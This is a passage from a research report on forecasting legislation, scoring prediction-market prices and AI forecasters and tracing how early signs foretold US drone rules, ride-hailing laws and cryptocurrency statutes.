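The table gives the squared error of each forecast, assuming all three prices refer to enactment in 2026. For comparison, it includes two simple forecasts, the 3.6% base rate for all bills and the Center for Effective Lawmaking's 31% for Senate bills that got past committee.

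| Forecast | Probability | Squared error if the bill dies | Squared error if it becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, 1 July | 48% | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| Market, 15 September | 19% | 0.036 | 0.656 |
| Market, 10 October | 5% | 0.003 | 0.903 |
| All bills in Congress | 3.6% | 0.001 | 0.929 |
| Senate bills past committee | 31% | 0.096 | 0.476 |

If the bill dies, the base rate for all bills beats the market on every date. That rate is so low that it would beat almost any forecaster on almost any bill that dies, but it is badly wrong on bills that pass, so the comparison needs both kinds. The 31% rate is a fairer benchmark for a bill that has come this far. If the bill dies, the market did worse than that rate in July and better in September.

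The fall from 48% to 5% does not show that the July price was wrong either, because about half of the bills that a well-calibrated market prices at 48% should die, with their prices falling towards zero. Suppose a critic thinks that bills priced at 19% pass only 4% of the time. One such bill would have a 96% chance of dying if the critic is right and an 81% chance if the market is well calibrated, so its death favours the critic by less than 1.2 to 1. If the market is well calibrated, about 19 out of 100 such bills should become law, and usually between 11 and 27. If the critic is right, about 4 should.

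No study appears to have scored prediction market prices across many bills. Such a study would need to record prices at a fixed time before each deadline, such as 90 days, and include every bill that had a market. Because traders open markets mostly on famous bills, it should compare these bills with others at the same stage, not with all bills in Congress. It should also count several contracts on one bill as one case.

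Market prices may be distorted too. Someone who owns a lot of cryptocurrency and would lose money if the CLARITY Act failed might bet against it as insurance, which would push the price below the bill's true chance of passing. Prices can also stay too high when a bill is unlikely to pass. In October, a trader who was certain the CLARITY Act would fail could pay 95 cents to receive a dollar at the end of the year. Many people might not bother for a 5% return, and the profit from pushing a price from 2% to 1% is even smaller.

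### AI systems against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare AI systems with people chosen for their forecasting record. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

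The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities. If the professionals lead by 20 points, the AI team typically gave the true outcome about 41% where the professionals gave it 50%. With a lead of 0.26, the AI team would have given it 49.9%.

Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system in the summer. Adding more systems to a team did not help beyond a point. A team of all 274 systems finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, much worse than a team of the best ten systems.

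The tournaments include questions about politics and law, but Metaculus does not publish a separate score for them. The spring round, which Wilson analysed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, included questions on how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether the US government would still list Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on a given date. The second question concerned a government decision, but not a new law. The spring questions resolved within about five months, while a bill can take up to two years to pass or fail.

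About a third of the spring's yes-or-no questions ended in "yes", but under 4% of bills in Congress become law. An AI system tuned to the spring questions may therefore expect too many laws. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own AI systems tells them to put extra weight on things staying as they are, which is good advice for bills but may not be enough to prevent this error.

A second comparison had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports on a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at forecasting. Forecasters can see a prediction market's price on some of the questions. Of 527 forecasters on the test, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none clearly did better. An AI forecast may therefore add little to the price for a bill with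 an active market. AI forecasts are more likely to be useful for the thousands of bills that nobody bets on.

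## Did the early signs foretell drone rules?

A long series of early signs preceded drone rules in the United States, and most involved the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. The signs usually predicted the right kind of rule, but they predicted its timing poorly.

### From advice to Part 107

In June 1981 the FAA published a circular advising people who flew model aircraft to stay below 400 feet, but compliance was voluntary. In February 2007, as businesses were starting to fly small drones, the agency stated in a policy notice that the 1981 advice did not cover commercial flights, which needed its approval.

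The notice was hard to enforce. The FAA tried to fine Raphael Pirker $10,000 for filming the University of Virginia from a drone in 2011, but a judge dismissed the case in March 2014, partly because the agency had never turned its policy into a rule. That November the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals, reversed the decision and held that a drone is legally an aircraft. Drones then came under rules written for aeroplanes, and anyone flying one for hire needed a commercial pilot's certificate, which takes 250 hours of flight time.

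In February 2012, Congress told the Department of Transportation to write a rule for small drones and to integrate drones safely into national airspace by 30 September 2015. It also let the department exempt low-risk drones from the usual safety certificate. The department granted the first exemptions in September 2014 and had issued thousands by June 2016, when the FAA published its rule for small drones, known as Part 107. The text of that rule, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), describes the exempted flights as similar to those the rule would allow.

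Part 107 lets people fly drones under 55 pounds for work if they pass a knowledge test, keep the drone in sight and generally stay below 400 feet. It loosened the law, but violating its conditions can bring penalties, so it counts as binding regulation.

The exemptions best predicted the content of the rule. Even the 1981 advice predicted the altitude ceiling better than the formal proposal did. In February 2015 the FAA proposed a ceiling of 500 feet, and the final rule lowered it to 400, which left a gap below the height where most crewed aircraft fly.

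The FAA wrote the advice for model-aircraft flyers, but they came under a binding limit later than others did. The 2012 statute barred the agency from making new rules for most of them. Congress imposed the 400-foot limit itself in October 2018.

### The signs scored

The table uses the same ten-year window suggested for purchasing rules. A sign counts as a hit if the binding rule followed within that time.

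| Sign | Date | Binding rule that followed | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to model-aircraft flyers | June 1981 | 400-foot limit for hobbyists, October 2018 | 37 years 4 months | False alarm |
| Policy notice on commercial drones | February 2007 | Part 107, June 2016 | 9 years 4 months | Hit |
| Statute ordering a small-drone rule | February 2012 | Part 107, June 2016 | 4 years 4 months | Hit |
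| First exemptions | September 2014 | Part 107, June 2016 | 1 year 9 months | Hit |
| Company trials of flight beyond sight | May 2015 | Part 108, still under review | 11 years 6 months so far | False alarm |
| Registration task force | October 2015 | Drone registration, December 2015 | 2 months | Hit |
| Committee on flights over people | February 2016 | Rule on flights over people, January 2021 | 4 years 11 months | Hit |
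| Statute on identifying drones remotely | July 2016 | Remote identification, January 2021 | 4 years 6 months | Hit |
| Statute on flights near sensitive sites | July 2016 | None by June 2025 | None | Probably a false alarm |
| Integration Pilot Program | October 2017 | Part 108, still under review | 9 years 1 month so far | Pending |
| Statute ordering a rule on flight beyond sight | May 2024 | Part 108, still under review | 2 years 6 months so far | Pending |

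Six of the nine settled signs were hits, a precision of 67%. But three of those hits preceded the same rule, Part 107, so the six hits cover only four separate rules. The list also started from well-known drone rules, and a list of everything the FAA has tried or recommended would contain more false alarms.

The result also depends on the length of the window. The 2007 notice becomes a false alarm if the window is five years, and the 2015 company trials are still pending if it is twelve.

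The drone registration rule came with almost no warning. The FAA announced a task force in October 2015 and published the rule on 16 December without proposing it first (FAA, 2015). A court struck the rule down for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it that December.

Remote identification imposes a new burden more clearly than Part 107 does, because it requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location. Its first sign was an order from Congress, not a pilot program.

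### Flight beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 requires the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone, which rules out most long deliveries and pipeline inspections. Companies can ask for a waiver, or for an airline-style certificate to deliver packages over longer distances. FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) counts seven drone operators with that certificate.

The main trial of more ambitious drone flights was the Integration Pilot Program, which a presidential memorandum created in October 2017. According to Nextgov's *Transportation Department Rolls Out New Program to Further Drive Drone Integration* (2020), 149 applicants competed for places and the FAA signed agreements with ten state, local and tribal governments, one of which dropped out in early 2019. The participants tested package delivery and flights at night, over people and beyond the pilot's sight.

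The participants still had to work within existing rules, using waivers where necessary. In its *IPP Final Report* (2021), the FAA calls the programme and others like it "building blocks" and expects their data to inform later rules. The pilot ended on 25 October 2020, and a successor called BEYOND started the next day with eight of the nine remaining governments.

Going straight from one trial to another can be a sign of delay. DOT OIG (2022), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that problems from the first programme had carried over into the second, and that nobody could say when flights beyond the pilot's sight would be economically viable nationwide. A summary of the audit on the news site HSToday lists problems with planning, data requirements and the FAA's organisation. A forecaster reading the audit in 2022 could reasonably have predicted that a rule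 was several years away.

Even so, the trials correctly indicated where regulation was heading. The first phase of BEYOND ran until 2025 and logged more than 70,000 flights, over 48,000 of them beyond the pilot's sight, according to the Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026). The department credits those flights with informing the coming rule. But it has an interest in crediting its own programme, and Congress had ordered the integration of drones five years before the first trial began. The trials may have improved the rule's details without making the rule more likely.

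The early signs predicted drone rules better on some subjects than others. The FAA allowed routine night flights and some flights over people in January 2021, a little over three years after the pilot began. But its committee on flights over people had reported in April 2016, so work on that rule began before the pilot.

### The wait for Part 108

In May 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to propose a rule on drone flight beyond the operator's sight within four months, and to issue the final version within 16 months of publishing the proposal. The FAA sent a draft to the White House, which did not finish its review before President Biden left office and sent the draft back, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The FAA resubmitted it in May 2025. The first submission was a poor predictor of when the proposal would be published, although submission usually means that publication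 is near.

The FAA published the proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) reports that it would allow routine flights up to 400 feet by drones weighing as much as 1,320 pounds with their load. The height limit would be the same as Part 107's, but the weight limit would be 24 times as high.

The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. This would affect private pilots, who had little reason to follow trials of package delivery. A trial can therefore predict a rule's main purpose without showing whom the rule will burden. The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to ask about this part of the proposal.

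The official record, FAA (2025), lists 1,025,014 comments on the proposal, compared with just over 4,600 on Part 107. Totals that large often come from mass campaigns, and many of the comments may be copies of the same letter.

The White House began reviewing the final rule on 10 July 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the deadline. By then it had lasted 146 days; the usual limit is 90 days.

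Anyone following official dates would have expected the rule much earlier. In a letter, the House Transportation Committee (2024) read the statute as requiring a final rule within 20 months of enactment, or by January 2026. In an executive order, the White House (2025) set a limit of 240 days, which ran out on 1 February 2026. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal's publication to issue the final rule, so the agency's delay in publishing the proposal moved the deadline to 7 December.

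Part 107 would have been a better guide to Part 108's timing than the official dates. It took 16 months and five days from proposal to final rule, and at the same pace Part 108 would be final on 12 December 2026.

The Part 108 rule will probably come out eventually, although proposals become less likely to be finished the longer they stay open, and this one has been open for 16 months. It has passed the stage at which agencies usually abandon a proposal, and the president wants it. *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), also reports that on 3 November the Transportation Department gave notice of a new system for storing Part 108 permits and aircraft records.

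The department announced a second phase of BEYOND on 27 August 2026. It will add as many as eight participants and study drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. The agreements end in September 2028 unless Congress extends the programme, according to Daleo's *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (2026). Part 108 does not settle these subjects, so the new trials are an early sign of whatever rule comes after it. If they take as long to produce a rule as the 2017 pilot did, that rule would arrive in the second half of the 2030s.

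### How late the rules were

Congress has set at least six deadlines for drone rules since 2012.

| What Congress ordered | Due | Done | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rule for small drones | August 2014 | June 2016 | 1 year 10 months |
| Safe integration of drones into national airspace | 30 September 2015 | Still incomplete | More than 11 years |
| A process for restricting flights near sensitive sites | January 2017 | Not by June 2025 | More than 8 years |
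| Rules or guidance on remote identification | About July 2018 | January 2021 | 2 years 6 months |
| Proposed rule on flight beyond sight | 16 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 11 months |
| Final rule on flight beyond sight | 7 December 2026 | Under review on 3 December | Not yet due |

In June 2025, the law firm Wiley wrote in *New Drone Executive Orders Seek to Bolster US Innovation and Airspace Security* that the rule on sensitive sites was still pending.

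The FAA and its parent department missed all five drone deadlines that have passed. The median delay was 1 year and 10 months for the three requirements they eventually met, but 2 years and 6 months for all five, because the two still unmet have the longest delays. For a new drone deadline, the statutory date plus about two and a half years is a better forecast than the statutory date alone.

The FAA has missed five deadlines in a row. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives it a 1 in 7 chance, or about 14%, of meeting a sixth. The estimate is crude because the misses share a cause, a cautious agency with a lot to regulate. A finished draft makes meeting the deadline more likely, but four days without a publication date makes it less likely.

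A missed deadline does not make an order a false signal. Three of the five orders produced what Congress had asked for. A company that prepared for remote identification in 2016 chose the right subject but paid for the preparation four years too soon.

### Chinese-made drones

Restrictions on Chinese-made drones came through defence law and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the early sign was a purchasing rule. In December 2019 Congress barred the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from buying or using them. The American Security Drone Act, passed as part of the annual defence act in December 2023, extended the purchasing ban to other federal agencies. Two years later it also stopped state agencies, universities and others from spending federal grants on the drones.

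Private buyers using their own money could still choose which drones to buy. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to put DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, on the FCC's Covered List, which the agency had already used to block new Huawei equipment. The Senate never voted on that bill, so anyone who tracked it alone would have recorded a failure, but a softer version went into the defence act that December. It gave national security agencies a year to decide whether equipment from DJI and another Chinese maker, Autel, posed an unacceptable risk. If none of the agencies decided, the FCC had to list the equipment.

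On 22 December 2025, a day before the year ran out, the FCC put foreign-made drones and their critical components on the list.

| Starting point | Time to the FCC's action |
|---|---|
| Pentagon purchasing ban, December 2019 | 6 years |
| American Security Drone Act, December 2023 | 2 years |
| One-year clock, December 2024 | 1 year |

The six-year lead time is close to that for Kaspersky software and longer than that for Huawei. The Huawei and drone bans are not independent cases, since much of the pressure for both came from Congress's worry about Chinese technology.

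The purchasing bans only partly predicted the content of the FCC's action. They were aimed mainly at China, but the FCC's action covered drones from every foreign country, including those made by European manufacturers. It was also milder than a purchasing ban in one respect, because it stopped approvals of new models but let shops keep selling those already approved, including DJI's.

The timing of DJI's listing was much easier to forecast than that of the FAA's rules. When the FAA misses a deadline, the old rules stay in place. Under the 2024 defence act, doing nothing would have put DJI on the list. This is only one case, but a forecaster should check what happens by law if an agency misses its deadline, and trust the date much more if the result is a ban.

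### What state laws predicted

State drone laws have been poor predictors of federal rules. Thirteen states passed them in 2013, many to limit police surveillance, and states including Florida and Idaho required a warrant for most police use. Congress has never passed a general warrant requirement for drones, and the FAA left privacy out of Part 107.

The federal and state governments were mostly regulating different things. The FAA controls flight safety, while states control their police and their laws on trespass and harassment. In 2017, a federal court struck down the parts of a Newton, Massachusetts, ordinance that required drone owners to register with the city and restricted where drones could fly. Federal agencies therefore have little to copy from state laws on state matters, and courts may strike down state or local laws on subjects that a federal agency controls.

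Sensitive sites are the closest thing to an exception. Texas restricted drone flights over places such as refineries and power plants in 2015, about a year before Congress ordered the FAA to create a national process in July 2016. But that order went unfulfilled for at least nine years, so the state law was followed by a federal instruction but, in that time, no binding federal rule.

### The European Union's common rules

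In Europe, national drone laws did come before a common rule. Until 2018, EU law left drones weighing less than 150 kilograms to the member states. France wrote its own rules in 2012 and other countries followed with different ones, so a company working in several countries had to learn each set. The EU's aviation safety agency began consulting on common rules in 2015. A 2018 regulation gave the EU power over drones of all sizes, and the European Commission published the detailed rules in June 2019. They applied from 31 December 2020, after a six-month delay during the pandemic.

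The EU's common rules came seven years after the French rules and about four years after the first consultation. National governments in Europe, unlike American states, had power over how small drones flew, so their laws covered the subject that the EU later took over.

The EU rules sort flights by risk. Low-risk flights, in sight and below 120 metres (394 feet), need no prior permission. Riskier flights, including most beyond the pilot's sight, usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and the most dangerous face requirements like those for crewed aircraft. The EU had a common legal route for flight beyond sight almost five years before the FAA proposed one, though operators often have to apply case by case, much as Americans do for waivers. The FAA consulted its European counterpart while working on Part 108, according to a meeting memorandum in the official record. But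 by then Congress had been pressing the FAA to integrate drones for more than a decade, so there is only weak evidence that the EU's rules led to the American proposal.

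## Did the early signs foretell ride-hailing laws?

Drone rules usually came years after the first signs of them. Ride-hailing laws came much faster, but several early signs pointed in the wrong direction.

Ride-hailing apps match passengers with drivers who use their own cars. Uber and Lyft began offering such rides in 2012, usually without asking cities for permission, and argued that taxi rules did not apply to technology companies. California's utilities commission at first ordered three companies to stop and fined each of them $20,000, according to Goodin and Moran (2017) in *Transportation Network Companies*. In September 2013 the same commission legalised the service statewide and created a new legal category for it, the transportation network company.

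Colorado passed the first statute in June 2014. The table combines yearly counts from Rosebrook's 2019 dissertation, *Uber Politics*, with a count of 48 states by June 2017 from the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*.

| Year | States passing their first ride-hailing law | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2 | 2 |
| 2015 | 24 | 26 |
| 2016 | 14 | 40 |
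| 2017 | 8 | 48 |
| 2018 | 1 | 49 |

Only Oregon did not adopt a ride-hailing law. By comparison, lotteries took 22 years to reach 27 states, and broad consumer privacy laws took eight years to reach 24. In DellaVigna and Kim's data, a third of the policies that began after 2000 had ten or fewer adopters after ten years.

Like the FAA's rule for small drones, most of these laws made a business easier to run but still imposed binding duties, such as insurance and background checks.

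### What made the laws spread so fast

A gap in insurance gave state legislatures a reason to act. A driver's personal policy often excludes driving for pay, but ride-hailing companies relied mainly on those policies while a driver was waiting for a request. In 2015 Uber, Lyft and many insurers backed a model bill from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of state regulators. The bill set minimum cover for a waiting driver at $50,000 for one injured person, $100,000 for everyone injured in an accident and $25,000 for property. Once the driver accepted a ride, the minimum rose to $1 million.

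The compromise settled the argument with the insurers, and companies could attach other provisions to the same bill. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report by two groups that campaign for workers, concludes that companies probably did this in many states.

Legislators also had a text to copy. Rosebrook compared Colorado's law with a model bill from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) and found that the definitions and main rules matched, apart from small adjustments. Democrats controlled Colorado's government when it passed the law. The draft that Rosebrook used seems to come from the papers for an ALEC meeting in December 2014, six months after Colorado acted, so ALEC may have copied Colorado. Either way, a forecaster could have seen by the end of 2014 that a model bill was available and that politicians in both parties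 might accept it.

The companies lobbied hard for these bills. Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016, according to Borkholder and colleagues, and it used its app to ask customers to sign petitions. In *By the People and for the People*, Wen, Walker and Yue (2024) fitted a hazard model to all 50 states from 2012 to 2019. The estimated chance of legalisation was nearly five times as high in a year with a petition campaign as in a year without one. A rise of one standard deviation in the companies' share of a state's lobbyists was associated with an increase of almost 50% in that chance. Laws in neighbouring states did not raise the chance, although they had done so for lotteries.

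Those estimates are probably less reliable than they look. A standard hazard model drops a state once it has acted, but this one has 400 rows, one for each state in each year, so it seems to count the years after a law passed as further successes. Uber also kept hiring lobbyists after most states had legalised its service, so some of the lobbying in the data came too late to have caused the law, though Wen and colleagues make no causal claim.

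They also found that states with petition campaigns adopted stricter safety rules, while states with more lobbying tended to adopt looser ones. The link between petitions and stricter rules appeared only where customers could edit the message to legislators. Some customers may have asked for protections that the company did not want, but the researchers could not see the messages.

The home-rental company Airbnb faced similar fights at the same time, but only a little over 20 states had passed short-term rental laws by the end of 2018. Rosebrook argues that states took over ride-hailing because they already regulated insurance, and left home rentals largely to cities because cities already regulated land use. This explanation rests on two industries, but a forecaster could easily have applied it in advance by asking which level of government usually handled the subject as the bill's supporters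 described it.

### City bans and the state laws that overrode them

Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019), in *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, studied 174 cities that Uber's low-cost ride-hailing service entered between 2011 and 2015. Using more than 8,000 news articles, they found that 62 of the cities (36%) soon banned it, including cities whose new rules were so demanding that a company left.

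In an otherwise average city, each additional term a mayor had won raised the chance of a ban by about 4 percentage points. Paik and colleagues suggest that long-serving mayors have closer ties to taxi companies and worry less about losing the next election. If so, a ban was a better sign of the mayor's circumstances than of what the state legislature would do.

Most states then took the decision away from the cities. Racabi's *State TNC and MC Legislation* counts 42 states whose ride-hailing laws override local rules. In Texas, about 20 cities had written their own rules by the end of 2016. Austin required fingerprint checks for drivers, and when its voters upheld the requirement in May 2016, Uber and Lyft left. A year later the legislature cancelled every local ride-hailing rule in Texas, and the companies returned.

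Even cities that moved cautiously could lose some of their powers. Atlanta had spent a year reviewing its taxi rules when Uber arrived in 2012. It still had not adopted new rules for taxis or any for ride-hailing by 2015, when Georgia passed a law limiting the city's power to regulate them.

Nobody can estimate a useful false-alarm rate for city bans, because every state except Oregon passed a ride-hailing law. That also makes the bans' precision in predicting a state law seem excellent. With Wen and colleagues' data, we can instead test whether bans made a state law more likely in a given year. Their estimate is a 36% increase in likelihood, with a margin of error from a 16% decrease to more than a doubling.

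Rosebrook (2019), in *Who Governs What?*, found a clearer pattern in state laws that overrode cities. States tended to pass them when ride-hailing companies lobbied, particularly in the year after a city had restricted the service. The two results are consistent if a ban mattered mainly where the company then lobbied the state.

There were exceptions. Illinois barred cities from being less strict than the state but let them be stricter. New York's law exempted large cities from its override. In July 2015, New York City's mayor dropped a plan to cap the number of ride-hailing cars, but the city imposed a cap in August 2018. In Oregon, a bill to override Portland's rules failed after news emerged that Uber had used software to avoid city inspectors, according to Mobility Lab, a transport research group.

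In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) studied Uber's conflicts in cities, state legislatures and courts. In their account, Uber first ignored the existing rules and got away with it, and politicians then wrote separate rules for the newcomer while keeping the old ones for taxis. They call the result "challenger capture" because Uber largely got the terms it wanted. Customers and drivers had little power and relied on the company, its rivals or lawyers to represent them. On this account, early enforcement showed only that the old rules and the new business were in conflict. Uber's ability to mobilise its customers was a better clue to who would win.

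Congress did not pass a general ride-hailing law. Going from one state to 26 in 18 months implies a growth rate of about 2.65 on Connor and Clauset's simplified curve, compared with 0.48 for privacy laws. If Congress acted once 25 states had passed laws, the curve would have predicted a national law by late 2015. But the companies had little reason to ask Congress for a law, because they already had state laws that they had helped to write.

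The American result was not a reliable predictor for other countries either. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) compares the United States, Germany and Sweden and finds that each responded very differently. The dispute centred on different issues in each country, which drew in different groups.

### Are drivers employees?

Whether drivers are employees is a separate question with its own early signs. Employees have rights such as a minimum wage and unemployment insurance, which independent contractors generally lack. Racabi found that 32 states' ride-hailing laws dealt with the question, usually by reinforcing contractor status. Under Utah's law, drivers are contractors, while other laws presume they are if the company meets four or five conditions.

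California went the other way in April 2018, when its supreme court adopted a test that treats workers as employees unless the company can show, among other things, that their work falls outside its usual business. The legislature wrote that test into a statute in September 2019. But in November 2020 voters approved Proposition 22, which made app-based drivers contractors with guaranteed minimum earnings and some benefits. Uber and several other app companies drafted the measure (Bisom-Rapp and Coiquaud, 2026). No other state appears to have passed a statute making these drivers employees, so the 2019 law seems to have been a poor predictor of other states' laws.

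Later laws improved drivers' terms without changing their status. Washington State set minimum pay and benefits in 2022. In November 2024 Massachusetts voters gave drivers the right to form unions and bargain, and California passed a similar law in October 2025, as part of a deal that also reduced the companies' insurance costs. The 32 early state laws were a good guide to drivers' status but not to the later pay and bargaining laws. Seattle's bargaining law of December 2015, which court challenges delayed, was an early sign of those.

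The European Union's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 is closer to California's 2019 law. It covers people who find work through apps, including delivery riders. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, national law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also requires a human to make decisions such as closing a worker's account. Each country decides which facts count as control, so the national versions may differ a lot.

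Spain passed a law in May 2021 that presumes delivery riders are employees. The law was an early sign of the directive, but it is narrower and is not by itself proof that Spain has met all the new requirements.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. That deadline has only just passed, and there appears to be no complete count yet of the countries that met it. Governments that missed it can be taken to the EU's court and fined, so most will probably comply eventually. Until they do, a platform can't tell from the deadline alone when its duties begin in a particular country.

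### The signs scored

The table uses the same ten-year window as the drone table. "Wrong direction" means a binding rule on the same subject followed but did roughly the opposite of what the sign suggested.

| Sign | Date | Binding rule that followed | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's orders to stop and fines | 2012 | California legalises ride-hailing, September 2013 | About 1 year | Wrong direction |
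| California's new legal category | September 2013 | Colorado's statute, June 2014 | 9 months | Hit |
| Colorado's statute, as a sign of federal law | June 2014 | None | None | False alarm |
| Insurance compromise | March 2015 | Texas's insurance law takes effect, January 2016 | 10 months | Hit |
| New York City's abandoned cap | July 2015 | Cap on ride-hailing cars, August 2018 | 3 years 1 month | Hit |
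| Seattle's bargaining law | December 2015 | Washington State's pay and benefits law, March 2022 | 6 years 3 months | Hit, by another method |
| Austin's vote for fingerprint checks | May 2016 | Texas cancels local rules, May 2017 | 1 year | Wrong direction |
| California court's employment test | April 2018 | California's statute, September 2019 | 1 year 5 months | Hit, then largely undone for drivers |
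| California's employment statute | September 2019 | Proposition 22, November 2020 | 1 year 2 months | Wrong direction |
| Spain's law on delivery riders | May 2021 | EU directive, October 2024 | 3 years 5 months | Hit, with national laws due by December 2026 |
| Massachusetts's bargaining vote | November 2024 | California's bargaining law, October 2025 | 11 months | Hit |

A binding measure on the same subject followed ten of the 11 early signs, but only seven pointed in the right direction. Both shares are probably too high, because this list, like the one for drones, starts from well-known laws.

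Two of the three reversals happened because the companies could appeal to someone who could overrule the first decision. In Austin's case they turned to the state legislature, and in the case of California's employment statute they turned to the voters. New York City kept its power over ride-hailing and revived its abandoned cap three years later. A forecaster who sees a new restriction should therefore check who could overturn it, and whether the companies have enough money and customers to persuade them.

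## Did the early signs foretell cryptocurrency laws?

Forty-eight states had ride-hailing laws within three years of the first one. For cryptocurrency, more than 12 years passed between the first US federal guidance and the first federal statute to set up a licensing system for any cryptocurrency product. That statute covers only stablecoins, which are tokens whose issuers promise to keep them worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. Congress has not passed a law for the rest of the market, while the European Union adopted one in 2023.

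A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can transfer without a bank, because a shared ledger records who owns it. Regulators can treat it as money, property, an investment like a share, or a commodity like gold. In the United States, each classification gives power to a different agency, and between 2013 and 2017 four agencies each chose a different one.

### Guidance that Congress later confirmed

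In March 2013 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau published guidance that treated businesses exchanging virtual currency for customers as money transmitters. They had to register, keep records and report suspicious transactions, as remittance firms already did. The guidance interpreted a rule that was already binding, so the bureau could enforce it at once. In 2015 it fined Ripple, the company behind a token called XRP, $700,000. Congress wrote the same position into the money-laundering statute in January 2021, which changed little for exchanges that had complied for years.

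Tax rules followed a similar course. In March 2014 the Internal Revenue Service announced that it would treat virtual currency as property, so anyone who sold it at a profit owed tax. In November 2021 Congress ordered brokers to report their customers' sales. The Treasury finished the main rule in 2024, and reporting began with the 2025 tax year. In December 2024 the Treasury issued a second rule, for trading platforms that run on software and never hold customers' tokens, but Congress cancelled it four months later.

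In both cases the agency already had the legal power it needed, and no other agency wanted it.

### Two state experiments

New York's financial regulator created a licence for virtual currency businesses in June 2015. Firms that hold, transfer or exchange tokens for New Yorkers must meet its standards on capital, cybersecurity and money laundering. Several exchanges left the state instead of applying. Few states copied the licence. Louisiana passed a licensing law in 2020, California in 2023 and Illinois in 2025, while most others relied on existing money transmission laws. Congress has still not created a federal licence for exchanges.

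New York's rules for stablecoins were a better predictor. In June 2022 the same regulator told issuers under its supervision to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens, let customers redeem their tokens, and have an accountant check the reserves every month. The federal law of 2025 contains all three requirements. Congress may not have copied New York, though, because the collapse of TerraUSD, a large stablecoin, in May 2022 had given legislators everywhere the same reason to demand reserves.

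To attract the industry, Wyoming created a charter in February 2019 for banks that hold cryptocurrency for customers, and required them to keep liquid assets worth at least 100% of their deposits. But the Federal Reserve decides which banks get direct access to the national payment system, and in January 2023 it refused Custodia, a bank with the Wyoming charter. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in October 2025. Congress has not created a federal version of the charter. Wyoming has had more influence through its senator Cynthia Lummis, who co-sponsored the stablecoin law and chairs the Senate's subcommittee on digital assets.

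### The securities regulator's claim

The SEC relied on a 1946 Supreme Court test, under which people are buying a security if they put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's efforts. In July 2017 the agency applied the test to The DAO, an investment fund run by software, and concluded that its tokens were securities. In April 2019 SEC staff published a framework listing the features that make a token more likely to be a security.

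The SEC followed its guidance with lawsuits instead of the rule a forecaster might have expected. It sued Ripple in December 2020 and the exchanges Binance and Coinbase in June 2023. Coinbase had formally asked for rules in July 2022, and the SEC refused in December 2023. By then it was fairly clear that the SEC was using guidance and lawsuits as a substitute for a rule.

The SEC abandoned this position after the change of president. It dropped its suit against Coinbase in February 2025 and the one against Binance in May. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes a radical change in approach under President Trump, whose SEC chair, Paul Atkins, used to advise the industry.

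The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, made a rival claim in September 2015, when it treated bitcoin as a commodity in an enforcement order. The CFTC can punish fraud in ordinary commodity sales, but it can't license the exchanges where they happen. So for a decade two agencies published conflicting signs about the same market. Together the signs were good evidence that some regulation was coming, but they couldn't show which agency would get the power, because only Congress could decide that.

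### The GENIUS Act

The SEC's early action on stablecoins was a poor guide to which regulator would supervise them. In early 2023 it warned Paxos, an issuer, that it might sue over a dollar stablecoin as an unregistered security. But the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025, provides that a stablecoin issued under its rules is neither a security nor a commodity. Bank regulators supervise the issuers, although a state can supervise those with up to $10 billion of tokens if its rules are similar enough. Issuers must back their tokens fully with cash, short-term government debt and similar assets, and they can't pay interest to holders.

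Official advice also did not predict who could issue the tokens. In November 2021 a group of regulators that advises the president recommended that Congress allow only insured banks to issue stablecoins, but the act lets other companies issue them too.

The text of the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law, was largely ready two years before it passed. A House committee approved a stablecoin bill in July 2023, but neither chamber voted on it before that Congress ended. The 2024 elections then changed who held office. Jenner & Block's *Mr. Bitcoin Goes to Washington* describes how the crypto industry helped reverse its own fortunes in those elections, and Fortune (2025) ranks the industry among the campaign's top political spenders. In Ohio, the industry's campaign group Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee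 and had held up crypto bills. The GENIUS Act became law six months after Trump took office.

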